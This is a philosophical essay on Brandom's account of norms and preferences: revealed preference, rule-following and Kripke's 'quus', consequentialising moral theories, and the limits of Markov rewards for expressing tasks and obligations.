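A Humean will say that the necktie example leaves out the most important part of the employee's reason, which is her desire to keep her job. A dress code gives her a reason only if she wants something that following it will get her. If she hoped to be fired, she would have no reason to wear the necktie. So that desire must have been part of her reason all along, and nobody mentioned it because most employees have it.

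Brandom denies that this follows. I can reasonably infer that a dry, well-made match will light if I strike it. The inference fails if the match is in a very strong electromagnetic field, holds again if the match is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks the field, and fails again if there is no oxygen in the room. The possible exceptions are endless, so the original inference can't have contained a hidden premise to rule out each of them. Philosophers call such reasoning *nonmonotonic*, meaning that a new premise can spoil a good inference. In the same way, a wish to be fired could spoil the inference from "I work at a bank" to "I shall wear a necktie", but this doesn't show that the opposite wish was already one of its premises.

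Brandom compares "I want to stay dry" to "if ... then" rather than treating it as a missing premise. People can infer wet streets from rain before they have any words for describing inferences. Once they have the word "if", they can say that the inference is good by saying "If it rains, the streets will be wet." Similarly, someone who opens her umbrella, stands under an awning or stays in the car when it rains already treats a family of inferences as good. When she says "I want to stay dry", she puts her endorsement of those inferences into words.

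This is a good answer to the claim that desires must be premises, but a Humean can use the match example to reply. People don't reason about oxygen when they strike a match, yet the match wouldn't light without it. Similarly, a desire could play no part in the employee's reasoning even though she would never put on the necktie without it. Brandom would say this explains what *causes* her to act, whereas he is discussing what *justifies* her action. A Humean can accept that distinction and still hold that a consideration can't justify an action to someone it could not motivate.

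Brandom argues that Gauthier can't say this, because Gauthier already accepts reasons that don't move the agent when he counts the smoker's stated preference for health as a potential reason. But that preference may move the smoker a little. He might want to be healthy and feel bad about each cigarette, but want the cigarette more. A Humean can therefore explain ordinary weakness of will as a weaker desire losing to a stronger one, without giving up her view. The necktie example counts against defining preferences as whatever turns beliefs into reasons, but it doesn't refute the view that all reasons depend on desires.

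The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, the volume in which Brandom's essay appeared, takes the Humean side for another reason. The reviewer thinks reasons independent of anyone's desires would be strange additions to the world. This is a serious problem for people who think values exist whether or not anyone recognises them, but less so for Brandom's minimal kantian, who can agree that no norm binds agents unless they acknowledge it. She only denies that acknowledging a norm is the same as wanting to follow it. For example, the bank employee can accept that the dress code applies to her while wishing it didn't.

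### Does "I prefer" only express an attitude?

*Expressivists* hold that when people say what is good or what someone ought to do, they are expressing attitudes similar to desires rather than describing anything. If we extend this idea to preferences, Ana's "I prefer Bach" expresses her liking for Bach, much as "mmm" expresses her enjoyment of a meal, and liking Bach doesn't commit her to buying a ticket.

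Brandom can accept that people sometimes talk like this. The person who favours electing the council by districts, but expects to change her mind, is only voicing an inclination. Brandom calls this *evincing* a disposition as opposed to endorsing it. But he argues that nobody can use such a statement as a reason, and Gauthier wanted preferences to supply reasons.

Expressivists also have trouble with complex sentences such as "If I prefer A to B, and B to C, then I ought not to prefer C to A." I can say this without having any of these preferences, so I am not expressing a liking for A when I say "I prefer A to B" within it.

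In *Inferentialism as an Alternative to Expressivism*, Chrisman discusses the same problem for sentences about what people ought to do, such as "Either Alex is there or Sarah ought to go." The expressivist Simon Blackburn suggested that someone who says this is "tied to a tree", meaning she must accept one branch if the other turns out to be false. Chrisman likes the image but doubts that expressivists can use it, because if being tied to a tree is a state of mind, they seem to need a new kind of mental state for each more complicated kind of sentence.

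Chrisman recommends treating commitments as public standings instead, as Brandom does. If someone says that either Alex is there or Sarah ought to go, and other people find out that Alex isn't there, they can hold the speaker to the claim that Sarah ought to go. They don't have to know the speaker's state of mind, and the speaker is responsible for the claim even if it was insincere.

This argument is stronger for "ought" than for "prefer". "I prefer A to B" could just describe the speaker's attitude, as "I have a headache" describes how she feels, and descriptions cause no trouble in complex sentences. But if the smoker is only describing his attitude, he can describe it truthfully and keep smoking without any conflict. To explain why he is falling short, someone who takes this view has to explain why the smoker's attitude sets a standard for what he does.

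### Refusing the first step

Brandom's argument starts from Gauthier's decision to let people have preferences that they are not disposed to act on. Behaviourists such as Gul and Pesendorfer would reject this, as would the economist Ken Binmore, who, according to *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, defends the same approach. Thoma also defends a behavioural reading. These theorists hold that the smoker's choices determine what he prefers, and that what he says about health is either false or about something else. Brandom's essay does not show that this position is inconsistent.

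But an economist who refuses the first step has to give up some criticisms. He can't say that the smoker acts against his own preferences, though he can say that the smoker's preferences change whenever he sees a cigarette, or that the smoker is wrong about what he prefers. He also can't say that the cyclic chooser has irrational preferences, only that she has none. This matters very little if he wants to predict cigarette sales, and Gauthier agreed that defining preference by choice might be good enough for economics. It matters much more if he wants a theory of when agents act irrationally. If we applied his definition to the accounts assistant, we couldn't even state the colleague's view that the assistant prefers accuracy but fails to act on it.

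The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews tries to avoid this problem by looking for weakness of will in the choices themselves. Someone who alternates between fasts and binges is obviously trying to diet and failing, whatever he says. What people say can also be misleading. Karen says she would rather read philosophy than watch television, but night after night she watches television. The reviewer concludes that she really prefers television and is deceiving herself.

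The example of Karen shows that a statement can lose credibility if the speaker never acts on it. Brandom can accept this, since he thinks that what people say they prefer normally matches what they choose. The example of the dieter helps the reviewer less. His record contains both fasts and binges, and it doesn't show which are the lapses. He might be a man who loves large meals and sometimes gives in to guilt. To decide between these explanations, the reviewer would draw on background beliefs about how people's choices usually fit together, and would judge the dieter's choices by their coherence. That may well give the right answer, but it makes coherence a standard that the dieter can fail to meet, and this standard doesn't come from his choices alone.

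Mentalists have a better way to resist Brandom. They agree that preferences are different from choices, but they take preferences to be inner rankings, not commitments. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes how economists can use their model to criticise a set of preferences without criticising any single one. Yolanda's preference for blueberries over strawberries is not irrational, but if she also prefers cherries to blueberries, she ought to prefer cherries to strawberries. A mentalist can therefore call cyclic preferences irrational, which the strict behaviourist could not do. This requires a rule about how preferences ought to fit together, but the mentalist doesn't have to say that each preference is itself a commitment.

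She can also answer the question about the foreign verb by saying that "glim" means "prefer" if speakers use it to report how they rank their options. Brandom doesn't discuss this answer in his essay. To rule it out, he would have to show that we couldn't tell when an agent had done something incorrect even from a complete description of its inner states and behaviour.

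## Why does Brandom deny that norms can be translated into facts about behaviour?

Brandom's main argument is in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994). The argument covers norms of every kind, including those for adding numbers and using words. In *Analytic Pragmatism, Expressivism, and Modality* (2014), Brandom says that Kant's most basic idea was that judgements and actions differ from other natural events because people are responsible for them. If you judge that it is raining, you are committed to what follows, such as that the washing outside is getting wet, and you have to give up any judgement that conflicts with it. A barometer whose needle points to "rain" has no such responsibilities. On this view beliefs are commitments too, so a theorist who explains preferences using beliefs still relies on commitments.

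Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment. Brandom's Pragmatist Take on Rule-Following*, traces the interest in norms to a practical question he finds in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), namely how we tell whether someone tried to do one thing and failed or succeeded in doing something else. The two employees disagreed about which of these the accounts assistant had done.

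### Rules for applying rules

On one view, which Brandom calls *regulism*, a norm is a rule that somebody has stated, and an act is correct if it follows the rule. Suppose the firm tells its accounts assistant to check the invoices whenever accuracy matters. The assistant can apply this rule incorrectly, for example by deciding that accuracy doesn't matter in a tax return. If every norm is a stated rule, there must be another rule for applying this one correctly. The firm might add that accuracy matters whenever a figure will leave the company, but this leaves it unclear whether a figure leaves the company when an employee reads it to a supplier over the phone. A third rule could settle that, but the assistant could misapply it too. However many rules the firm writes, it will need another to determine what counts as following the last one.

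The same thing happens in logic. In a story Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts A and also accepts that if A is true then B is true, but won't accept B. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that anyone who accepts the first two must accept B, but the tortoise still won't accept B. Adding more premises wouldn't help, because the tortoise would still have to *draw* the conclusion from them.

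Brandom concludes that some acts must be correct or incorrect even though nobody is consulting a rule, but not that stated rules are useless. He says the norms for such acts are *implicit in practice*. For example, most English speakers say "a big red balloon" and will correct a learner who says "a red big balloon", but few of them could state the rule about adjective order.

### Too many patterns

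Brandom rejects *regularism*, the view that the norms implicit in what people do are just patterns in their behaviour, and that an act is incorrect if it breaks the pattern. The problem is that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns.

Suppose a pupil writes 2, 4, 8, 16. If he is doubling, the next number is 32. But he might be working out the most pieces he can cut a circle into by joining two, three, four and then five points on its edge with straight lines. With six points, the most he can get is 31. If he writes 31 next, he has either doubled incorrectly or counted pieces correctly, and the first four numbers don't show which.

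There are infinitely many other possibilities. Take the formula

2ⁿ + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, one of the brackets is zero, so the formula gives 2, 4, 8 and 16 whatever k is. For n = 5 it gives 32 + 24k, which is 100 if k is 17/6. So whatever the pupil writes next will be correct under some rules that fit his earlier answers and incorrect under others.

Brandom calls this the *gerrymandering* problem, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants. It resembles the difficulty of inferring a reward from behaviour, but Brandom asks how there can be mistakes at all. If the norm is whatever pattern the behaviour fits, an unexpected answer only shows that the pattern was more complicated than we thought.

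A regularist could reply that the norm is the simplest pattern that fits people's behaviour. The simplest pattern is often a good predictor of what people will do next, but norms can be complicated and people can simplify them by mistake. British shops have to charge value added tax on chocolate-covered biscuits but not on cakes. A new cashier who charges it on everything sweet is following a simpler pattern than the law, but she is overcharging for cakes.

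### What someone is disposed to do

The pupil's dispositions go beyond the record, since they include what he would write if he carried on. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that dispositions still can't explain what makes an answer correct.

Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant a different operation, "quus":

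x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum he has done so far fits both operations, but if he meant quus, he should have answered 5. The sceptic asks which fact about him makes 125 the right answer.

Brandom argues that norms can't be reduced to dispositions, because if the correct act is whatever an agent is disposed to do, the agent can't be disposed to do the wrong thing. He generalises Kripke's objection to the view that a person means addition by "plus" because he is disposed to give the sum, such as 125 for 68 + 57. Someone might reliably forget to carry when adding long columns of figures. If his dispositions determine which operation he means, he is performing some other operation perfectly rather than adding badly. Kripke also objects that people's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime.

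Computer programs can make mistakes reliably. Microsoft Excel accepts 29 February 1900 as a date, although 1900 was not a leap year. Microsoft has kept this behaviour for compatibility with an older spreadsheet program, so Excel's disposition to accept the date is stable even though the date is wrong.

The best reply is to consider only what someone would do under good conditions, with enough time, memory and attention. The person who forgets to carry might get every sum right if he were less tired. Kripke answers that we can't say which conditions are good without knowing which answers are mistakes. That may not always be true, since we can often tell that someone is tired without checking his arithmetic, and some philosophers look to biology for an independent account of normal conditions. But some people keep making the same mistake when they are wide awake, and more time or memory won't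 necessarily correct it.

### What a community is disposed to punish

Excel is wrong by the calendar that people use, which suggests that the standard for an individual lies in other people's dispositions. Kripke thought that we count someone as adding if his answers agree with ours often enough, but he didn't offer this as a definition of the right answer.

Brandom objects to the idea that "the community" decides what is correct, because only its individual members make judgements, and they can disagree. To say whose judgements count, we have to say who belongs to the community and who is an expert, and he considers those questions normative too. For example, a London clerk who dated a letter to Paris 29 February 1700 was right by London's standard but wrong by that of Paris, because Britain had not yet adopted the Gregorian calendar, which had no such date.

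Another proposal is that behaviour is incorrect if others are disposed to punish it. Brandom imagines a tribe whose members beat anyone who enters a certain hut without showing a leaf from a particular tree. Nobody has stated a rule, but on this proposal entering without a leaf would still be incorrect. This is better than looking only at who enters the hut, because the beatings can show that there is a rule even if most people break it.

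But the tribe can punish people wrongly. If someone shows the right leaf and a short-sighted guard beats him, the beating doesn't make his entry incorrect. We would have to say that an act is incorrect if it is *correct* to punish it, which requires a norm for punishing. The gerrymandering problem also applies here, because any finite number of beatings fits many rules about whom to beat.

A punishment can itself be a change in what someone is entitled to do. The tribe might punish someone who enters without a leaf by withdrawing his right to attend a festival, so that attending becomes incorrect for him. If the penalty for attending anyway is the loss of another right, an observer could follow the penalties for a long time without reaching a physical one, such as a beating. Brandom allows that a practice could consist of "norms all the way down", with each norm backed by further norms and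 never by a punishment that can be described without reference to norms.

The tribe may also be disposed to stop the short-sighted guard and apologise to his victim. A defender of dispositions who includes these reactions can say that the guard made a mistake, but still can't say that the whole tribe is mistaken if everybody's dispositions agree and nobody would ever change them.

For entry to a hut, this may not be an objection, because it is hard to see what else could make the tribe's settled practice wrong. In arithmetic, though, if everyone on Earth became permanently disposed to say that 68 + 57 is 115, we would want to say that they were adding badly, unless they had come to mean something else by the words. So the argument against reducing norms to community dispositions is only as strong as the case that there are norms everyone could break at once.

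### Translation, determination and use

It is easy to slide from the failure of these definitions to a much stronger conclusion. Three claims about normative words need to be kept apart:

- *No translation*: no sentence without normative words means the same as "Ana ought to pay".
- *No determination*: the non-normative facts don't settle whether Ana ought to pay. Two worlds could be exactly alike in what everyone does, thinks and would do, but Ana ought to pay in only one of them.
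- *Describable use*: we can say, without using normative words, what people have to do in order to use the word "ought".

Brandom accepts that norms cannot be translated into facts about behaviour. In *Making It Explicit*, he says that we can replace talk of people's commitments only with talk of when it is *proper* to treat them as committed. The arguments about number series and punishment support this, because each attempted definition either leaves out the possibility of error or uses another normative word.

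Examples of a pupil continuing a number series don't establish that the non-normative facts leave norms undetermined. A few numbers on a page don't determine a rule, but all the facts about the pupil, his teacher and everyone they have ever talked to might.

Words such as "I" and "here", which philosophers call *indexicals*, show that facts can determine whether a sentence is true even when the sentence can't be translated into a description of those facts. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He then thought "I am making a mess" and stopped. No description can replace "I" in that thought. If he had forgotten his own name, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept on walking. But his discovery didn't require any additional fact about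 the supermarket. The facts about who is speaking and whose sack is torn settle whether "I am making a mess" is true.

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom also argues that although indexicals such as "I" and "here" can't be translated into other words, the rules for using them are easy to state. If a person S says "I am hungry", S is committed to the claim that S is hungry. If S says "It is raining here" at a place L, S is committed to the claim that it is raining at L. Neither rule uses an indexical, except to quote one. Somebody who knew only names and coordinates could learn to follow these rules, and could then say things that she couldn't say before.

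Normative words might work the same way. An anthropologist could record when people say "you ought to", what they do to someone who ignores it, and which replies make them withdraw it. With a complete enough record, engineers could build a machine that used "ought" as people do. But the record would contain no sentence that meant "Ana ought to pay", and no answer to whether she ought to.

The comparison only shows that this is possible in principle. The rules for "I" and "here" avoid indexicals but use the normative word "committed", so they don't show that we can describe the use of *normative* words without using any.

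Although Brandom attacks regulism and regularism, he allows that someone can describe the use of language in normative terms and still hope to explain those terms later in non-normative ones. He also warns against contrasting how people ought to use a word with how they actually use it, because using a word correctly is something that people actually do. If a child points at a whale and says "fish", an observer can describe what she actually did either as making a sound in response to a large animal or as misapplying a word.

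If the non-normative facts do determine norms, a defender of revealed preference can say that a complete description of dispositions includes everything that makes it true that an agent is committed to accuracy, even though it never mentions commitment. But the description would probably have to cover much more than the agent's own choices. Whether the Londoner's date was right depended on which calendar other people used, so no list of his own choices could settle it.

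### What "ought" does

Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism Normative Pragmatism*, says that when we make normative claims "we are not representing or describing how the world is". In his view, we use "ought" to talk about what people are committed to when they say and do things. The word lets speakers state an assessment that they could otherwise show only by how they treat one another. He thinks normative facts seem mysterious only because philosophers assume that "ought" describes something, as "red" and "heavy" do, and then look for the thing it describes.

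Suppose Ana says she'll bring the tent on a camping trip, and the day before they leave, Ben tells her "You ought to be packing the tent." He has been keeping track of what each of them is committed to, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. By saying "ought", Ben treats Ana as bound to do something and asks her either to do it or to explain why she needn't. If she forgets, the prediction "You'll be packing the tent tonight" would be wrong, but Ben's "ought" claim would not be, and he would have a reason to complain.

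Brandom compares normative words like "ought" to modal words, which express possibility and necessity. According to *Modality and Normativity*, a chapter of *Between Saying and Doing*, English-speaking philosophers deeply distrusted modal words for roughly the first two-thirds of the twentieth century and hoped either to define them in terms they found clearer or to do without them. But scientists rely on modal notions all the time. Someone who calls a coin copper can infer that it would melt if she heated it to 1,100°C, even if nobody ever heats it. Saying that copper *must* melt at that temperature makes the inference explicit. Brandom thinks that "ought" similarly puts into words something that people already do when they judge and act.

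This account explains why a list of facts about Ana's behaviour wouldn't amount to Ben's reminder. But the reminder could still describe something, because people often do two things with one sentence. "There's a bull in that field" describes the field and also warns someone not to cross it. Ben could likewise be describing Ana's obligation and holding her to it.

It is also unclear how closely "ought" and "committed" are related. Brandom compares commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison is wrong and doubts that commitment is a normative concept at all. On most accounts, if you are obliged to do something, you are also permitted to do it, but the man who promises to lend you his neighbour's car is committed to lending it without being entitled to. Similarly, someone who believes that all whales are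 fish and that Moby Dick is a whale is committed to the belief that Moby Dick is a fish, but it would be odd to say that he ought to believe it, since he ought to give up one of his premises. If commitment to a belief depends only on what follows from one's other beliefs, a theorist might be able to describe it without saying what anyone ought to believe.

### Are the attitudes normative too?

Brandom's positive proposal is that people's attitudes create norms. When people treat one another as committed and entitled, some of them really are committed as a result. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes the chapter that introduces this proposal as one of the least satisfactory in the book. The most common complaint, as Kiesselbach explains it, is that Brandom has to choose between two bad ways of describing the attitudes.

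Brandom could describe the attitudes without normative words, as dispositions to beat, scold, praise and so on. But attitudes described this way fit infinitely many norms, for the reasons he himself gives against regularism. If he instead describes them as *correct* or *incorrect* attitudes, he assumes what he set out to explain. The philosopher Gideon Rosen compared this to being told that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correct to attribute it to Vermeer, which is true but doesn't explain what makes a painting a Vermeer.

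Brandom chooses the normative description and says that "we are always already inside the game of giving and asking for reasons". He thereby avoids the gerrymandering problem, because he no longer claims to derive norms from bare behaviour, but he doesn't answer Rosen. Anandi Hattiangadi goes further and argues that Brandom's account is inadequate by his own criteria. *Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019) reports her charge that the account fails to avoid both the regress of rules and the reduction of norms to regular behaviour. Salis thinks that a better understanding of sanctions, together with an expressivist reading of Brandom, can answer it.

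Kiesselbach argues that the circle is real but harmless, because it lies in the practice being explained, not in the explanation. His main example is money. A dollar note has value because many people are disposed to exchange it for goods, and each has good reason to accept it because the others will. Once there is a market, people's attitudes jointly create a standard, and any one person can be wrong about what something is worth. A man who says a new Rolls-Royce is worth only $1,000 is wrong, even if he wouldn't pay more for it himself.

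Kiesselbach adds that a theorist who makes claims about value also takes part in the market. Suppose she says that a note is worth one loaf of bread and everyone else thinks it is worth two. The others will hurry to buy her notes for a loaf each. This may bring the price down towards one loaf if the market is small, but she will end up poor if it is large.

He thinks language works similarly. A customer orders water and the waiter brings tea, because he uses "water" for any liquid that is at least 99% H₂O. The customer says that in a restaurant "water" means clear H₂O, and the waiter starts using the word that way, at least with her. By stating the correct use, she has helped to make her statement true. She could instead have adopted his usage and asked for cold, bottled H₂O with nothing added, but with many other speakers around, it is usually easier to correct him.

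Kiesselbach applies this to Wittgenstein's pupil, who continues a series of even numbers correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004 and 1008. When we say that these numbers don't belong in the series, we show how we are disposed to continue it, and our disposition is part of what makes the pupil's answer incorrect. Kiesselbach doesn't think it is a special difficulty that the series never ends. A computer can also be disposed to keep adding two, and he thinks the puzzle was how a step can be incorrect, not how anyone can be disposed to take infinitely many steps.

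The example of money shows that a circle of attitudes can be harmless, but it also helps Brandom's opponents. An economist can say what a note is worth without using normative words, by saying what people would exchange for it. If other norms are like prices, people's dispositions determine them too. Kiesselbach resists a reduction by imagining a Martian who knows the position of every particle on Earth and can predict everything we say. He thinks that in one sense the Martian still wouldn't know what our words mean, because it couldn't take part in our conversations and we wouldn't accept its authority over how we speak. This is a reason to think that the Martian's vocabulary can't replace ours, but the particles could still determine what our words mean.

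Kiesselbach also discusses a community in which everybody suddenly starts calling tea "water" in restaurants. He says we can call them all wrong by their own standards, since we can imagine ourselves as members. But another theorist could say that they had changed the meaning of the word, and Kiesselbach considers the dispute gratuitous unless both theorists can point to an inconsistency in the new usage. This is a large concession, because if nothing settles whether a community has broken its old norm or adopted a new one, there is sometimes no fact about which norm it is following.

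By the end of his paper, Kiesselbach no longer claims to explain how norms arise. He describes what people do when they talk about norms, and thinks the original request for an explanation was a mistake. This is consistent, but it gives Rosen most of what he wanted. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, also reads *Making It Explicit* in a way that avoids both reduction and circularity, but his reading has a drawback too, since he has to correct Brandom's own account of what the book does.

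### Is there anything to explain?

Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, rejects the problem itself. In *Explaining the Normative* (2010), he argues that philosophers such as Brandom describe ordinary behaviour in normative terms and then insist that only norms can explain it. He thinks habits, training, beliefs and people's ability to understand one another explain everything that needs explaining.

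Turner compares norms to taboos. An anthropologist can explain why islanders won't touch a chief's food by saying that they believe it is taboo and have learned to fear the consequences. The belief helps hold their society together, but the anthropologist doesn't have to share it. Similarly, Turner would say that Ana packs the tent because she has learned to keep her word and expects Ben to be angry if she doesn't, and that we don't need to add that she is really bound to pack it.

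Brandom would likely reply that Turner can't take this attitude to every norm at once. The anthropologist can describe the islanders' beliefs about food without sharing them, but Turner relies on standards of good reasoning when he presents evidence, draws conclusions and says that other philosophers have made mistakes. If those standards were like taboos, his readers could explain why he accepts his conclusions without having any reason to accept them themselves.

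This reply shows that Turner needs normative words to argue. It doesn't show that norms cause or explain anything people do, and Turner has the better case on that point. A researcher who traced every step of the accounts assistant's computation could explain, without mentioning what it ought to have done, why it read the summary 80 times. The employee who says the assistant should have checked the invoices is judging those 80 choices, not explaining them, and the researcher's explanation would be just as good if her judgement were wrong.

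## Can obligations be written into a utility function?

A defender of revealed preference can accept that no description of behaviour means the same as "Ana ought to pay" and still reply to Brandom. The defender can describe an agent's options finely enough that keeping a promise, or telling the truth, is an option with its own utility. If this always works, the agent's duties become preferences, and the option with the highest utility is the one that duty requires.

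### The last apple as a separate option

Sen's dinner guest takes an apple unless it is the last one. A utility function can represent his good manners as a preference by assigning 2 to taking an apple that isn't the last, 1 to going without, and 0 to taking the last apple. The guest then always chooses the available option with the highest utility.

Giving "the last apple" its own utility makes the theory harder to test. If taking any apple has the same utility, a guest who isn't indifferent must take an apple from both bowls or from neither. With a separate utility for the last apple, some utility function will fit whatever he does.

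How much we lose depends on how general the new description is. Suppose we offer a guest ten foods, each once from a full bowl and once as the last piece. He accepts or declines each of the 20 offers, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of choice. If declining always gets 0 and we rule out ties, the number of patterns that fit depends on how we assign the other utilities:

| Utilities | Patterns that fit |
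| --- | --- |
| One number for each food, whether or not it is the last piece | 1,024 |
| One number for each food, with a ban on taking any last piece | 1,024 |
| One number for each food, minus the same penalty for any last piece | 59,049 |
| A separate number for each food in each bowl | 1,048,576 |

A general ban on taking the last piece is thus as easy to refute as a simple taste for each food. Only the last row fits every possible behavior, as Shah's function for the twitching robot does.

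The observer still has to find out where the ban applies. The guest will finish the apples in his own kitchen, and at dinner he will take the last one if his host insists. An observer who knows the rule of manners can predict these exceptions instead of adding them one at a time after watching him. This is a good reason to learn the norm, but it doesn't show that the finished description must contain normative words.

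### Turning moral theories into rankings

Moral philosophers have tried the same thing on a larger scale. *Consequentialism* holds that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by how much happiness they contain, so it can require a judge to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for avoiding such results, which is to include in the outcome whatever matters about the act under a given moral theory. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. Philosophers call this *consequentialising* the theory, and Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that it can be done for any plausible moral theory.

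The simplest version of the recipe fails even for promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If broken promises are bad, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his, but most people think he shouldn't. The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking, so that in Abe's ranking his own broken promise is worse than Bert's and Carl's together. This suits defenders of revealed preference, since they always fit a utility function to a particular agent.

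Brown argues that some theories resist the recipe. He represents a moral theory by the outcomes it permits an agent to choose from each menu. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking, the same for everyone, puts the permitted outcomes at the top of every menu. He proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: which outcomes are right to choose from a menu doesn't depend on who is choosing.
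- *No moral dilemmas*: every menu contains at least one right choice.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong on one menu, then y is wrong on every menu that contains x.

Abe's duty violates agent neutrality. A theory can violate dominance, for example, by counting an act as right if it produces at least 80% as much wellbeing as every alternative. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the one worth 80 is wrong, because 80% of 120 is 96, and the other two are right. If we replace the 120 with a 60, the options worth 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking fits both sets of verdicts, since it would have to put the 100 above the 80 and also level with it.

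Brown's proof also shows how to build a ranking when the conditions do hold. Option y ranks at least as high as x if y is a right choice when only x and y are available. The ranking covers every pair because there are no dilemmas. If it weren't transitive, some y would rank at least as high as x, and some z at least as high as y, but z would rank below x. Then z would be wrong when x is the only alternative, so dominance would make z wrong when all three are available. If y were right on that menu, dominance would also make z wrong when y is the only alternative, but z is right there because it ranks at least as high as y. So y would be wrong too, and the same reasoning rules out x. The menu would then have no right choice, which the ban on dilemmas excludes.

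Someone could try to rescue the 80% rule by describing options more finely, so that "the 80 when the best alternative is 120" and "the 80 when the best alternative is 100" can have different ranks. Brown objects that many rankings would then fit equally well. Nobody chooses between outcomes from different menus, so we can move them up or down relative to each other without changing any verdict. This is a bigger problem for a consequentialist who believes in a single good than for an economist who only needs some function that fits, although the economist's function would then contain many comparisons that no choice could test.

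Moral dilemmas are harder to write into a utility function. If a man has promised to be in two places at ten o'clock, a strict theory may hold that he does wrong whatever he does. But among finitely many options, at least one always has the highest utility, so a utility function can't mark them all as wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Peterson would allow a cyclic ranking, in which every option loses to another, but no utility function can represent a cycle. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Brown agrees, and he thinks it is good news for consequentialism that it can't accommodate them, because this shows that the view rules something out. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further, arguing that even standard Kantian and Aristotelian ethics resist being recast as consequentialist.

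Absolute duties are hard to represent in a utility function once there is risk. Dreier suggests giving a broken promise a "lexically prior negative weight", so that no amount of anything else can make up for it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition rules this out. Suppose an agent prefers keeping a promise and gaining £10 to just keeping it, and prefers just keeping it to breaking it. Continuity then implies that the agent will accept some risk of breaking the promise in order to gain £10. If breaking it lowers utility by a million units and each pound adds one, the agent will accept a risk of up to about 1 in 100,000. This objection to utility functions is weaker than it may seem, because someone who refused every risk of breaking a promise could make almost no promises.

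### Tasks that no reward can express

Engineers face a narrower version of the problem, because most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no such reward can express. In one example, with two states and two actions, the task is to choose a different action in each state.

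Suppose a robot visits two doors every night and either locks each one or leaves it open. Its owner wants exactly one door locked and doesn't mind which. Let a be the extra reward for locking the front door rather than leaving it open, and b the extra reward for locking the back door, so that locking both earns a + b more than leaving both open. Then b must be positive for locking only the back door to beat leaving both open, but negative for locking only the front door to beat locking both.

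The remedy is to enlarge the state to include what the robot has already done. Its owner can then reward it for locking the back door if the front is unlocked, and for leaving the back door unlocked if the front is locked. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows too quickly for a system to learn from them. With 30 doors, there are over a billion possible histories. But to get exactly one door locked, the robot only has to remember whether it has locked none, one or more than one.

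Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that a reward function can't easily express the desire to keep a promise unless the state includes the relevant history. They suggest alternatives such as *reward machines*, which track the stage a task has reached. To record promises, a programmer has to decide which sentences count as promises, what fulfils them, and who can release the agent from them. The programmer then attaches a number, the reward, to "acting against an outstanding promise", much as the guest's 0 was attached to "the last apple". Most of what we know about the obligation is in the description of the options, and the number adds only how much the obligation counts.

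Abel and colleagues also found that such tasks are not rare. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward made exactly those policies the best. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no such reward.

A designer may still be able to get a robot to behave in one particular way. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy best. But training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that when a designer has several goals, each with its own reward, a single reward can rank all policies as she intends only if her ranking matches the one given by a weighted sum of those rewards.

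Many ordinary instructions can't be expressed as a weighted sum of goals. Suppose a firm wants its accounts assistant to answer as fast as possible, provided that it gets at least 95% of the figures right. An improvement from 90% to 95% then matters a great deal and one from 95% to 100% doesn't matter at all, but a weighted sum gives the same credit for both. A weighted sum also can't put accuracy strictly before speed. Even if a unit of accuracy counts for as much as 1,000 units of speed, the assistant scores higher by giving up a thousandth of a unit of accuracy for two units of speed.

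Skalse and Abate also consider the instruction to always be *able* to return to the start. A programmer who knows the house can penalise a robot for going through any door that locks behind it, but different doors lock in other houses. No single reward works in every house, because the reward depends only on what the robot does, while the instruction concerns what it could do.

These limits apply to a single Markov reward, and machines can avoid some of them. Existing algorithms handle thresholds and strict priorities directly, and a utility function over whole histories could handle the cases of the two doors and the promises.

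### Breaking a duty and paying a cost

A utility function may still leave something out even if it always ranks highest the option that the agent's duties require. Imagine a squeamish guest who thinks the last apple in a bowl is always bruised. He has the same utilities as the polite guest, namely 2 for an ordinary apple, 1 for nothing and 0 for the last apple. If the host says that nobody else wants it, the polite guest will take it and the squeamish one won't, so a defender of revealed preference can tell them apart by adding this option. But suppose that each of them absent-mindedly takes the last apple. The squeamish guest has an apple he doesn't like, while the polite guest owes the others an apology. In terms of utility, both got 0 when they could have had 1.

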